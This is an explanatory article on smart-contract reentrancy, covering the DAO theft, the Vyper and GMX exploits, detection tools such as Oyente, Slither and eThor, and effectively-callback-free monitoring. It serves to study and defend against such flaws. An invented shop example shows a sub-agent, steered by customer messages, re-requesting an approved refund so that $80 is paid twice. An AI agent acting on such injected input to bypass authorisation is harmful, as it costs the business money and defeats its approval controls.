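# Verifying AI Agents' Tool Calls with Smart-Contract Reentrancy Analysis

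## What reentrancy is and how AI agents call tools

Reentrancy occurs when a program receives a new call while an earlier call to it is still unfinished. This is often harmless, and plenty of ordinary software relies on it. It becomes a security flaw when the new call arrives partway through an update, because the program then acts on out-of-date records. The best-known cases come from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of about $908.6 million in losses from reentrancy attacks.

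Contracts hold money and are hard to change after release, so researchers have spent ten years on methods that find reentrancy flaws in compiled code or prove there are none. In an AI agent, a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Like contracts, agents make calls inside calls, and some of those calls spend money or need somebody's permission. Whether the contract methods can help check agents depends on the details of both, and contracts are the easier place to start.

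### The DAO

The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation) was a venture fund without managers that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. Investors paid in ether and received votes on which projects to fund. On 17 June 2016, Ethereum's creator, Buterin, announced that somebody was emptying the fund. Buterin (2016) wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker had called the fund's "split" function, which let an investor leave with a share of the money, then called it again from inside the split. Each repeated call paid out again, all within one transaction.

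Accounts of the loss differ, mostly because the price of ether fell while people were still counting. An open letter that claimed to come from the attacker put the amount stolen at 3,641,694 ether. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued the loss at more than $60 million, about a third of the fund, and reported that the price fell from over $21 to around $12.93 within a day. The attacker's ether was worth about $76 million at the higher price and about $47 million at the lower one, so the $50 million in Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto-currency panic* refers to the same theft. *Smart contract security*, an undated guide from the Ethereum project, values the loss at over $1 billion using later prices. The $150 million in Abraham, Golan-Gueta and colleagues (2018), *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to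 Smart Contracts*, appears to be what the whole fund had raised. Morris's figure is the most useful because it uses prices from the days of the theft.

The real split function is long. Abraham and colleagues reduce the flaw to a small contract that keeps a credit for each client and one balance for itself. Between calls, the credits should add up to the balance:

$$\sum_{o} credit[o] = balance$$

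Clients put money in with one function and take all of it out with another. In outline, the withdrawal works like this:

```
withdrawAll(client):
    amount = credit[client]
    if amount > 0:
        balance = balance - amount
        client.pay(amount)       # outside code runs here
        credit[client] = 0
```

Reentrancy can occur at the line that makes the payment, because on Ethereum the recipient can itself be a contract, whose code runs when the money arrives. That code may make a callback, which is a new call to the payer before the payer's original call has ended.

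Suppose an honest client and an attacker have each deposited 100 ether. The first time the attacker's code for receiving money runs, it calls `withdrawAll` again. The table shows how the state changes through the outer call and the inner call that starts during it.

| Step | Contract's balance | Attacker's credit | Honest client's credit | Attacker's ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
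| Outer call finds a credit of 100 and lowers the balance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Outer call pays; the attacker's code takes over | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inner call finds a credit of 100 and lowers the balance | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inner call pays | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Inner call clears the attacker's credit and ends | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Outer call clears the credit again and ends | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

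The honest client still has a credit of 100 ether, but the contract has nothing left. If the attacker had made the same two withdrawals one after the other, the second would have paid nothing because the attacker's credit would already have been zero, and the contract would have kept its remaining 100 ether.

The credits and the balance already don't match in the second row of numbers, before anything has gone wrong. Almost every program has such mismatches briefly, because it cannot change two records at the same instant. The mistake in `withdrawAll` is letting untrusted code run during one of them.

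### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to clear the credit before making the payment. *Security Considerations*, part of the manual for Solidity, the main language of Ethereum contracts, generalises this into a rule called checks-effects-interactions. A function should do all its checks, then update its own records, and only then make external calls. Moving the last line of `withdrawAll` above the payment makes the inner call read a credit of zero and skip the payment, so the attacker withdraws only their own 100 ether.

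According to the Solidity manual, early contracts often waited for an outside call to return without an error before they recorded its effects. This was a natural precaution against erasing a client's credit for a payment that never arrived. The manual's repaired version clears the credit first, attempts the payment and then requires that the payment succeeded. If it did not, the whole call fails and the machine restores the credit.

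The rule must be applied carefully because any call to another contract can lead to reentrancy, even if no money moves, and the called contract may alter a third one on which the caller depends. Ressi and colleagues add that the rule alone does not cover every vulnerable pattern. One exception is read-only reentrancy, in which outside code reads a misleading value from the half-updated contract without changing anything in it.

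The other standard repair is a lock. The contract keeps a variable that is true while a withdrawal is in progress, and `withdrawAll` fails if it is called during that time, so the inner call in the attack above would fail immediately. OpenZeppelin's *Security*, a documentation page for a library of contract code, lists a ready-made lock called ReentrancyGuard, which programmers attach to the functions they want to protect.

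A lock protects only the functions that check it. In *Relaxed Effective Callback Freedom*, Albert, Grossman and colleagues describe a version of the DAO contract that locks withdrawals but not deposits. If a client deposits money during a withdrawal, the withdrawal then resumes and sets the client's credit to zero, so the deposit is lost. The contract stays solvent, with more money than it owes, but it has reached a state that no series of separate calls could produce. Locking the deposit function as well prevents this, but the lock then blocks harmless callbacks along with harmful ones. Abraham and colleagues found many contracts that used callbacks in Ethereum's history up to June 2017.

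### The machine and the tools of analysis

On the day of the theft, Buterin also invited developers to apply for grants to build better safety tools, including formal verification and symbolic execution. The tools that followed work mostly on bytecode and depend on how Ethereum executes it.

Bytecode is the series of low-level instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The blockchain stores a contract's bytecode, so an analysis at this level examines the code that will run and doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It also has fewer forms to handle, since Solidity offers two ways to write a call to another contract, but Ressi and colleagues point out that both compile to the same `CALL` instruction. In bytecode, the faulty withdrawal reduces to a read from storage (`SLOAD`), then a `CALL`, then a write to the same place in storage (`SSTORE`).

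The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes the bytecode. A user starts a transaction by calling a contract, which may call other contracts, and those may call more. Each contract has its own storage, which other contracts cannot write to directly. Every instruction costs gas, the unit in which users pay for computation, so no transaction can run forever.

Proofs about contracts rely on certain features of this machine, such as running only one call at a time. When a contract calls another, it stops at that instruction and waits, so nothing can interfere with it in the middle of a calculation. Re-entry can begin only at an outgoing call, and an analyst can list those calls from the bytecode.

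If an error reaches the top of the chain of calls, the EVM also undoes the whole transaction, including any payments. If a contract catches the failure of a call it made and carries on, the EVM undoes only the failed part. The repairs above depend on this undoing, and so does the idea of stopping an attack while it happens. Abraham and colleagues argue that a monitor inside the EVM, combined with the undoing of bad transactions, could have prevented the theft from the DAO.

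Finally, a contract's code is public. According to the Solidity manual, everything in a contract is visible, even variables marked as private. This helps attackers, but it also lets an analyst examine the exact program that holds the money. However, Abraham and colleagues note that nobody can reason about all the code that will ever interact with an existing contract, because anyone can add a new one at any time. They therefore look for conditions on the contract itself that hold whatever its callers do.

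Symbolic execution covers many inputs at once by running a program on unknown values and recording the conditions for taking each path. Let the attacker's credit be an unknown number $c$. The test in `withdrawAll` splits the run into two paths. If $c > 0$, the run continues to the payment, and if $c = 0$, it ends. Suppose a callback during the payment calls `withdrawAll` again. In the faulty version, the stored credit is still $c$, so the inner payment also requires $c > 0$. In the repaired version, the stored credit is already zero, so the inner payment requires $0 > 0$, which is impossible.

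An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Given $c > 0$ twice, it finds that they can and returns an example, such as $c = 100$. Given $c > 0$ and $0 > 0$, it finds that they cannot, which rules out the double payment for every possible credit $c$. The solver has to use the machine's arithmetic. Computer integers have a largest value, and if a program lets them wrap around, adding 1 to the eight-bit number 255 gives 0, so even $x + 1 > x$ can be false. A solver may also run out of time on difficult conditions and return no answer.

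### One turn of an agent

In an invented example, a shop uses an AI agent for customer service and requires a manager's approval for any refund above $50. Each approval is good for one refund. A customer wants $80 back for a broken lamp, and a manager has approved it.

The harness is the ordinary code around the language model. It passes text to the model, then reads and carries out the model's tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function or an outside service. At the start of a turn, the harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. In this case, the model's reply contains a tool call that names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount, 80.

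No money has moved yet. The model has only produced text, and only the harness has access to the payment account. The harness now runs the authorisation check, which decides whether this call, with these arguments, may go ahead. Because 80 is more than 50, the harness looks for an approval for this order, and it finds an unused one. It then runs the refund tool and adds the result to the conversation as a line of text, such as "refund of $80 sent". The model reads the conversation, including that line, and generates the next reply, which might be a message to the customer or another tool call.

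The payment account and the record of approvals are privileged state, meaning data or powers that only authorised calls may change or use. They have the same role as the balance and credits in the DAO.

### Ordering and nesting

A safe refund system needs at least two properties. One is the ordering property, which requires every path to a privileged call to pass the authorisation check first. The shop would violate this property if it added an exchange tool that refunds price differences by sending requests straight to the payment service, skipping the check. A customer who swapped an expensive lamp for a cheaper one could then receive $80 without approval.

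The nesting property holds when calls made while another call is unfinished cause only results that separate calls could also cause. Suppose that the exchange tool is gone and the check runs before every refund, but the refund tool asks a second agent to draft a notice to the customer before it pays, and marks the approval as used only at the end. The second agent can also request refunds (sub-agents are one of several ways a tool can be reentered). If something in the customer's messages leads it to request this refund again, the harness finds the approval unused and allows the call. This time the second agent only drafts the notice, and the inner refund pays $80 and marks the approval as used. The outer refund, which has already passed its check, then resumes and pays another $80. If the two refunds had been requested one after the other, only one would have been paid.

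The DAO contract had the ordering property because it checked the client's credit before every payment. The inner call also ran this check and read the latest value in storage. But that value was out of date, because the contract had sent 100 ether and had not yet reduced the credit. An auditor who asked only whether the check comes before the payment would have approved the contract.

Conversely, a withdrawal function with no check at all can have the nesting property, since anybody could empty the contract with separate calls and nesting them adds nothing. So proving either property does not prove the other. Ressi and colleagues call a contract exploitable only if nesting lets an attacker reach a final state that the same calls, made without reentrancy, could not reach in any order. Abraham and colleagues call a contract effectively callback-free when every run with callbacks has an equivalent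 run without them.

It is not yet clear how far the methods that establish ordering and nesting for contracts can do the same for AI agents' tool calls. The shop example shows where problems are likely. A harness may run several tool calls at the same time. A refund that has reached the customer's bank is not reversed when a later step fails. And a language model chooses the next call, so an analyst cannot read the behaviour line by line as with bytecode.

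## How analysers search contract bytecode for reentrancy

A bytecode analyser has to work out the orders in which a contract's instructions can run, and then whether outside code can enter the contract a second time and gain by it. *Making Smart Contracts Smarter* (Luu, Chu and colleagues, 2016) presented Oyente, the first such tool for Ethereum. Oyente flagged 8,833 of 19,366 contracts, about 46%, as vulnerable in some way. Dozens of tools have followed, and they differ widely in what triggers a warning.

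### From instructions to solver queries

The analyser first cuts the bytecode into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branch in the middle. It then builds a control-flow graph, with a node for each block and an arrow for each possible jump between blocks. This is awkward for EVM bytecode because a jump instruction does not contain its destination. The machine takes the destination from its stack of working values, and an earlier instruction may have calculated it. Most programs only move destinations around on the stack, so the analyser can trace them. But if a destination depends on data from the blockchain, the analyser cannot complete the graph in advance and should report a failure.

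Some tools build the graph while they execute the code symbolically. *Hunting for Re-Entrancy Attacks in Ethereum Smart Contracts via Static Analysis* (Chinen, Yanai and colleagues, 2020) describes one such tool, RA. At a conditional jump, RA takes the destination and the condition from the stack and sends two queries to an SMT solver to check whether the condition can be true and whether it can be false, given the conditions already on the path (its path condition). RA keeps the path that jumps if the condition can be true, and the path that carries straight on if it can be false. Often both are possible, and RA stores one of the paths to explore later.

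Execution of a contract's bytecode always starts at the same point, whichever function the caller wants. The first four bytes of the caller's data identify the function, and the code compares them with each public function's identifier in turn. RA leaves those four bytes unknown, so a single symbolic run branches into every public function.

To analyse re-entry, RA must also follow calls out of the contract. It ends a block at each `CALL` and `CREATE` (the instruction that makes a new contract), records where to return, and continues into the other contract's code. A dummy contract stands in for the attacker's and calls back into the contract under analysis. Because the bytes that identify the called function are unknown, the callback can go to any public function.

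RA then compares two situations. Let $f$ be a function that makes an outgoing call, and let $g$ be the function that the attacker calls back. The set $S$ holds the path conditions when $g$ runs after $f$ has finished, and the set $N$ holds those when $g$ runs during $f$'s call. RA reports a vulnerability if

$$\exists n \in N \;\; \forall s \in S : \; \neg (n \equiv s)$$

In words, at least one path condition from the nested run has no equivalent among those from the separate runs. In the faulty `withdrawAll` from the previous section, $f$ and $g$ are the same function. A second payment requires only $c > 0$ if it happens during the first, but $0 > 0$ if it happens after the withdrawal has finished, so RA reports the function. In the repaired version, a second payment requires $0 > 0$ in both cases.

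RA repeats this for every pair of functions. A contract of 356 bytes with one pair took 21 seconds, and one of 2,516 bytes with twelve pairs took almost nine minutes. To save time, RA assumes that outgoing calls succeed, since the attack needs them to, and abandons any path on which the EVM would undo the transaction. Mueller argues in *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and ACTUAL Profit* that the EVM is simple enough for an analyser to cover every path of a typical contract, which is rarely practical for desktop programs.

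Chinen and colleagues write that RA produces no false alarms and misses nothing. Their evidence is five example contracts, so the claim is much too strong. RA also ignores gas, cannot handle more than two closely dependent contracts, and does not support `DELEGATECALL`, an instruction that runs another contract's code on the caller's storage.

### What each tool counts as reentrancy

Most tools use a test that needs less computation than RA's comparison of nested and separate runs. Ressi and colleagues took the tools' rules from papers and documentation, and read the code where the documentation was too vague.

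| Tool | Input | What triggers a reentrancy warning |
|---|---|---|
| Oyente | Bytecode | The conditions for reaching a call can still hold after a hypothetical second entry |
| Mythril | Bytecode | A low-level call passes on more than 2,300 gas, and a write to storage follows |
| Securify | Bytecode | A write to storage depends on an earlier call |
| Vandal | Bytecode | A call passes on enough gas, has no lock, and updates to storage follow |
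| Slither | Source code | Any of five variants of "an effect follows an outside call", some of which count log messages or harmless effects |

Oyente and Mythril execute contract bytecode symbolically. Securify and Vandal turn the bytecode into a database of facts, such as which writes can follow which calls, and query it in Datalog, a logic language. Slither matches patterns in Solidity source code. Mythril ignores payments made with two older Solidity commands, `send` and `transfer`, because they give the recipient only 2,300 gas, which is too little to make a re-entering call.

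These rules can give opposite results for the same contract. For example, suppose a withdrawal function is safe because of a lock. The contract must write to storage to release the lock after the payment returns. Mythril's rule, as Ressi and colleagues state it, flags this function because a write follows a call. Vandal's rule exempts it because of the lock, and Oyente's rule passes it because the closed lock makes the conditions for a second entry impossible to meet. However, Chinen and colleagues report that Oyente misses attacks that re-enter through a different function of the contract.

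Ressi and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed definition of reentrancy in practice. Tools differ in whether they accept a lock as adequate protection, count read-only reentrancy, and treat every `DELEGATECALL` as dangerous. These differences carry over to machine-learning detectors, because researchers usually train them on labels that these tools produced.

### The 2026 benchmark

To measure the effect, Ressi and colleagues built two test sets. One has 432 contracts from earlier research collections, mostly written in old versions of Solidity, and some contain flaws that researchers planted. Three members of the team checked every label by hand and found that 28 of the 145 contracts listed as reentrant in the earlier collections were safe. The other set has 143 examples of under 30 lines each, written for Solidity 0.8 to isolate particular patterns. These examples are deliberately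 hard, so scores on them do not estimate how often a tool fails in ordinary use.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of a tool's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of vulnerable contracts that it flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot precision \cdot recall}{precision + recall}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On the first set, every warning from Securify was correct (precision 1.00), but it flagged only 48% of the vulnerable contracts (recall 0.48), so its F1 was 0.65.

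The team tested 12 conventional tools, 10 machine-learning models and 9 language models. This is a selection of the scores, with Oyente in an updated version called Oyente+:

| Detector | Type | F1, 432 contracts | F1, 143 small cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | Conventional | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Oyente+ | Conventional | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Securify | Conventional | 0.65 | Failed on all |
| Mythril | Conventional | 0.61 | 0.67 |
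| Vandal | Conventional | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| CodeBERT | Machine learning | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost | Machine learning | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini | Language model | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | Language model | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss | Language model | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| gpt-4o | Language model | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The paper's abstract reports that the best tools and machine-learning models score 0.87 on the first set, compared with 0.96 for the best language model. On the second set, the scores are 0.76 and 0.82. In the results table, however, Slither reaches 0.92 on the first set and gpt-oss reaches 0.85 on the second, so the language models' lead is smaller on the first set and larger on the second than the abstract reports.

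The conventional tools struggle partly because of their age. Eleven could process at least some of the older contracts, but four of those eleven failed on every newer one. Vandal crashed or gave no answer on 69% of the older contracts and 78% of the newer ones. The tools that did run often contradicted each other. Ressi and colleagues say in one passage that at least six tools agreed on 78 of about 120 vulnerable contracts, but in another they give the number as 38. Even if the higher figure is right, about a third of the vulnerable contracts lacked that much agreement.

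The comparison favours the language models because their prompt included an informal version of the procedure the researchers used to label the contracts, while each conventional tool applied its own definition of reentrancy. Slither and Mythril lost points on some of the simplest cases partly because they treat log messages and errors differently from the benchmark. The researchers also used four language models, including o3-mini and o4-mini, to look for labelling mistakes, and they acknowledge that this may have helped o3-mini's score. It can't fully explain the language models' results, because gpt-oss was not one of the four and did best on the small cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Ressi and colleagues expect newer ones to do better. Still, gpt-oss missed a quarter of the vulnerable small cases, and language models provide no proof that a contract they label "safe" is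 safe.

### Proving that a second entry cannot reach a call

Most of the conventional tools can't prove a contract safe either. Oyente can miss flaws, so finding none is weak evidence that a contract is safe, and it can also raise false alarms. A proof has to cover every possible run, including runs that involve contracts not yet written. A sound analysis does this by replacing the real machine with a simplified one that can do everything the real one can, and possibly more. If the simplified machine cannot reach a bad state, the real one cannot either. The analysis raises a false alarm when only the simplified machine can reach a bad state.

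Schneidewind, Grishchenko and colleagues (2020), in *eThor*, built such a machine out of Horn clauses. A Horn clause is an "if–then" statement with any number of conditions, joined by "and", and a single conclusion. Their tool, eThor, translates each instruction of a contract into a few of them. For an addition at position 7, the main clause looks roughly like this:

$$State_7(x, y, rest;\ storage;\ \ell) \;\Rightarrow\; State_8(x + y, rest;\ storage;\ \ell)$$

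If the contract can be at instruction 7 with $x$ and $y$ on top of the stack, then it can be at instruction 8 with their sum in their place. The level $\ell$ is 0 during the original call to the contract and 1 during any call that re-enters it, however deep. When a value depends on something unknown, eThor replaces it with $\top$, which stands for every possible number. Adding anything to $\top$ gives $\top$. eThor doesn't track gas, so another clause allows any instruction to fail, as it would if the gas ran out.

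eThor treats unknown contracts as hostile in its clauses for `CALL`. When an outgoing call returns, the contract's storage may hold any values. Before the call returns, the contract may start again from its first instruction at level 1, with the storage it had when the call was made. When one re-entering run finishes, another may start with the storage it left. An attacker can therefore call any public functions in any order, but cannot write to the contract's storage directly.

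The rule about leftover storage is meant for cases like a small bank contract in the eThor paper. Its withdrawal function has a lock, but the function that releases the lock is public. During a payment, an attacker can release the lock and then withdraw again. The withdrawal function looks safe by itself, and the fault appears only when the two callbacks happen in sequence.

The property that eThor checks is single-entrancy. A contract is single-entrant if, once another contract has re-entered it, it cannot make any further call until that inner run ends. eThor turns this into a question about reachability, that is, whether any chain of clauses leads to a call instruction at level 1:

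$$\neg \exists\, pc : \; code[pc] \in \{\texttt{CALL}, \texttt{CREATE}, \ldots\} \,\wedge\, State_{pc}(\ldots;\ \ell = 1)$$

A solver searches for such a chain. If none exists, the contract is single-entrant. Schneidewind and colleagues proved that every real run has a counterpart among the clauses, provided the contract doesn't use `DELEGATECALL` or the older `CALLCODE`.

The faulty `withdrawAll` fails this check because the inner call reaches the payment, and adding a lock to the function makes it pass. The other repair, which clears the credit before paying, is safe but still fails the check. While the contract pays one client, a second client with their own credit can withdraw, and that makes a call inside a call. Nobody loses money, since the same two withdrawals could have happened one after the other. Conversely, the contract from the previous section that locked withdrawals but not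 deposits is single-entrant if its deposit function makes no calls, yet a deposit made during a withdrawal still disappears. Single-entrancy therefore stops repeated payouts like those in the DAO theft, but neither it nor the nesting property implies the other.

The eThor evaluation used contracts collected from the blockchain for ZEUS, an earlier tool. After cleaning, 720 distinct programs remained, and eThor finished on 95.4% of them with a limit of ten minutes per query.

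| Measure | eThor | ZEUS |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Sensitivity (vulnerable contracts flagged) | 100% | 11.4% |
| Specificity (safe contracts passed) | 80% | 99.8% |
| F-measure of sensitivity and specificity | 88.9% | 20.4% |

The F-measure in this table uses specificity where F1 uses precision, so it differs from the benchmark's F1 score. The researchers counted 195 vulnerable and 517 safe contracts, so a specificity of 80% means roughly 100 false alarms, or about a third of eThor's warnings. Its F1 would therefore be close to 0.8. "Vulnerable" here also means "not single-entrant", so flagging a harmless contract like the repaired `withdrawAll` counts as a correct detection. The sensitivity of 100% may be slightly too high, because the researchers rechecked by hand only the contracts that at least one of the two tools had flagged, and could have missed a flaw that neither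 tool caught.

Later users may struggle to repeat any of this. Ressi and colleagues list eThor as not working and give no score for it in their benchmark.

### Why earlier tools were not sound

ZEUS flagged only 22 contracts in that test, 21 of them correctly, although its developers had described it as sound. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2021) examined the soundness claims made for ZEUS and three other tools and found that none was justified. Schneidewind, Scherer and Maffei, who wrote the paper, also developed eThor, a competing tool, but they supply small contracts that anyone can use to check their main objections.

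Securify has one set of patterns meant to show that a contract is vulnerable and another meant to show that it is safe. One of the safety patterns is meant to show that storage never changes after a call, a property close to reentrancy. It accepts a contract if no `SSTORE` instruction can follow a `CALL`. However, it also accepts a version of the DAO contract that an attacker can empty. This version keeps its records through a library, using `DELEGATECALL` to run the library's code, which changes the contract's storage after the payment. The pattern misses this change because the contract's own bytecode contains no `SSTORE`. Researchers have found counterexamples to 13 of Securify's 17 patterns.

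Securify also had a fault at an earlier stage. When a jump's destination depended on blockchain data, Securify produced a version of the program without the jumps and continued, so any later proof applied to a different program.

ZEUS translates Solidity source into another language and runs existing verification software on the result. It checks each function in isolation to see whether it can re-enter itself. The review's counterexample has a locked withdrawal function beside a public function that flips the lock, much like the bank contract above. ZEUS also modelled failed calls incorrectly, keeping changes that the EVM would have undone. It passed any contract whose source did not contain Solidity's explicit `call` construct, although there are other ways to call a contract.

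NeuCheck searched the source text for a `call` followed by an assignment to a stored variable, so it also fails on the library example. The fourth tool, EtherTrust, was an early prototype of eThor. Members of the eThor group built it and found errors in its simplified machine.

A soundness claim depends on every stage of the analysis: the model of the machine, any translation or clean-up of the program, and the conversion of the intended property into the pattern the tool checks. A mistake in any of these can let an unsafe contract through. ZEUS used established verification software, but that software could not correct errors in the program and property it was given.

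### A lock in the source but not in the bytecode

In July 2023, attackers exploited a mismatch between source code and bytecode in contracts written in Vyper, a Python-like language for the EVM. Programmers use Vyper's built-in lock by writing `@nonreentrant("lock")` above a function. Functions marked with the same name in the brackets are supposed to share one lock, so while any of them is running, a call to any other should fail.

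According to the post-mortem by Vyper's developers, compiler versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 gave each function its own reentrancy lock, even when functions shared a lock name in the source. While moving the code that assigns storage slots to variables, the developers had removed a check for whether a lock of that name already had a slot. An attacker still could not re-enter the same function, but could re-enter a different one that should have been locked.

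The developers fixed the fault in version 0.3.1, in late 2021, without realising what it meant for contracts already in use. The description of the first repair treated the fault as wasted storage. The compiler's summary of variable locations was also misleading, because it listed only one location for each lock name. The fault became public on 30 July 2023, when attackers began to drain trading pools on the exchange Curve. The first pool lost $11 million, according to Chen's *Vyper hack timeline*.

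Chen and other investigators found the cause within hours by turning the bytecode back into something readable. In outline, the two functions began like this:

```
add_liquidity:
    if storage[0] is not 0: fail
    storage[0] = 1

remove_liquidity:
    if storage[2] is not 0: fail
    storage[2] = 1
```

The source had one lock, but the bytecode had two. Analysing only the source means assuming that the compiler translated it correctly. Analysing the bytecode is not enough by itself, because a rule that only checks each function for a lock would have found one in both functions. The analysis has to track storage slots closely enough to show that setting one lock does not set the other.

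Vyper's developers called for more testing and for formal verification of the compiler's output. Chen disagrees that the case shows a need for formal verification, since one simple test would have caught the fault. The developers' account supports Chen, because until version 0.3.1 the compiler had no test in which one locked function calls another with the same lock name. But such a test helps only future versions of the compiler, so somebody has to examine the bytecode of contracts already on the blockchain. According to the US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-39363*, harm also required particular conditions in the contract, so the compiler version alone did not show which contracts were exploitable.

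### A lock around one contract out of several

On 9 July 2025, an attacker took about $42 million from GMX, a trading platform. BlockSec's *#4 GMX Incident* (2026) traces the theft to reentrancy across several contracts. GMX used a contract called OrderBook for customers' orders, a vault for the assets, and a third contract to track the average price of bets on falling prices. To carry out an order, GMX briefly opened the vault to calls. The normal routes to the vault updated the average price before calling it.

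One kind of order ended with an ether payment, which could go to a contract. The attacker's contract received such a payment while the vault was still open and called the vault directly, without the price update. Repeating this lowered the recorded average by a factor of more than 50. The pool's share price depended on that average, so the attacker could buy shares and redeem them for far more than they were worth.

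OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in the security organisation's list of the ten main risks for contracts, attributes the loss partly to missing locks. BlockSec explains more precisely that the function that made the payment had a lock, but it covered only OrderBook, and the attacker's call went to the vault. The attacker later returned most of the money but, as DL News reported, kept ether worth about $5.1 million.

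An analyser that examined OrderBook alone would have found a working lock. To find the flaw, it would have had to treat the three contracts as one program and check that the vault never accepts a trade before the average price is up to date. That check is specific to GMX, and no general rule about calls and writes includes it.

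## Proving that nested calls do no more than separate calls

Most of the tools in the previous section look for suspicious arrangements of calls and writes, so they disagree about locks and harmless callbacks. In *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts*, Grossman, Abraham and colleagues instead defined a condition, effectively callback-free (ECF), which requires that nested calls do no more than separate calls could. This condition has led to a monitor that checks runs one at a time and an analysis that can prove a contract safe for every run.

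### The definition

Suppose a contract $o$ receives a callback during a run $\pi$. The run is ECF for $o$ if some run $\pi'$ without callbacks to $o$ starts with $o$ in the same state and leaves it in the same state:

$$\exists\, \pi' \text{ without callbacks to } o: \quad start_o(\pi') = start_o(\pi) \;\wedge\; end_o(\pi') = end_o(\pi)$$

A contract is ECF if every possible run of it is ECF. Its state here means the contents of its own storage. The replacement run may consist of several separate calls, and the other contracts may behave differently in it, because the definition only requires that $o$ could have got from the first state to the last without callbacks. The code of $o$ must stay the same. A contract that calls itself directly makes no callback under this definition, since a callback has to pass through another contract.

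Albert and colleagues illustrate the idea with a variable $x$ that starts at 0. In a program that produces their numbers, an outer function multiplies $x$ by 5, calls another contract and then adds 5. During that call, a callback adds 1 to $x$.

| Order of steps | Values of $x$ | Final $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original run: ×5, callback +1, +5 | 0, 0, 1, 6 | 6 |
| Callback moved to the start: +1, ×5, +5 | 0, 1, 5, 10 | 10 |
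| Callback moved to the end: ×5, +5, +1 | 0, 0, 5, 6 | 6 |

Moving the callback to the start changes the result, but moving it to the end does not, because adding 1 and then 5 gives the same total as adding 5 and then 1. The run is ECF because only one of these reorderings has to preserve the result.

Grossman and colleagues proved that every state an ECF contract can be in between calls is also reachable without callbacks. This makes it much easier to prove things about those states, because one can ignore callbacks and treat a call to outside code as a step that returns an unknown value and leaves the contract's storage unchanged.

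They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to try to prove that no credit in the small DAO contract is negative and that the credits add up to the balance. Dafny could not prove this even for the repaired contract if the payment might change any of the contract's fields. When they specified that the payment leaves the fields unchanged, Dafny found a proof. That proof holds on the real machine for the repaired contract, which is ECF, but for the faulty contract it would hold only on a machine that rejected every run that is not ECF.

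Checking only the contract's own storage can miss some attacks. A run with read-only reentrancy is ECF because deleting the callback leaves the contract in the same final state, but the harm falls on another contract. The check may also miss the GMX theft, in which the attacker called the vault while OrderBook's call was unfinished. If the vault had no unfinished call of its own at that moment, it received no callback.

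### A test on reads and writes

The number of possible reorderings grows exponentially with the length of a run, so trying them all soon becomes too slow. Grossman and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition from databases. A database often processes several transactions at once and must ensure that the result is the same as if it had processed them one after another. It can do this by tracking which transactions touch the same data.

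Their algorithm cuts a run into segments, starting a new one whenever control passes from one contract to another. For each segment $t$ it records the set $R(t)$ of fields that the segment reads and the set $W(t)$ of fields that it writes. Two segments commute, meaning that they can safely change places, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes:

$$R(t_1) \cap W(t_2) = \emptyset \;\wedge\; R(t_2) \cap W(t_1) = \emptyset \;\wedge\; W(t_1) \cap W(t_2) = \emptyset$$

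In the DAO attack, three segments of the faulty `withdrawAll` are enough to settle the matter. The paper numbers them $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_4$.

| Segment | Part of the run | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | Outer withdrawal, up to its payment | Attacker's credit, balance | Balance |
| $t_2$ | Inner withdrawal, up to its payment | Attacker's credit, balance | Balance |
| $t_4$ | Outer withdrawal, after its payment | Nothing | Attacker's credit |

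To get rid of the callback, the algorithm has to move the whole inner withdrawal either before the outer one or after it. If it goes before, $t_2$ must change places with $t_1$, but both write the balance. The outer withdrawal therefore has to come first. If the inner withdrawal goes after, $t_2$ must change places with $t_4$, but $t_2$ reads the credit that $t_4$ writes. So the inner withdrawal has to come first:

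$$outer \prec inner \prec outer$$

No order of the calls satisfies both constraints. The algorithm draws each constraint as an arrow between calls and reports a violation when the arrows form a cycle. The conflict between $t_2$ and $t_4$ is the flaw, because the inner withdrawal read the credit before the outer one had cleared it.

In the repaired contract, the outer withdrawal clears the credit before it pays. An inner withdrawal still conflicts with the steps before the payment, so it cannot move ahead of the outer one. It can move after the outer one, though, because the outer withdrawal reads and writes nothing once it has paid. The result is two ordinary withdrawals in a row, the second of which pays nothing.

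If there is no cycle, the run is ECF. A cycle does not prove that the run is not ECF, because the test checks only which fields a segment touches, not what the segment does with them. In the example with $x$, every step reads and writes $x$, so no two steps commute and the test finds a cycle, although the run is ECF. In exchange, the test is fast, with a running time that grows at most in proportion to $nm^2$ for $n$ calls and $m$ segments.

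### Replaying Ethereum's history

Grossman and colleagues built the test into geth, a program for running an Ethereum node, and replayed the blockchain's history from its start in July 2015.

| Period | Runs | With callbacks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2015 to 30 March 2017 | 81,097,421 | 128,670 | 3,315 |
| 30 March to 23 June 2017 | 15,311,650 | 155,662 | 6 |

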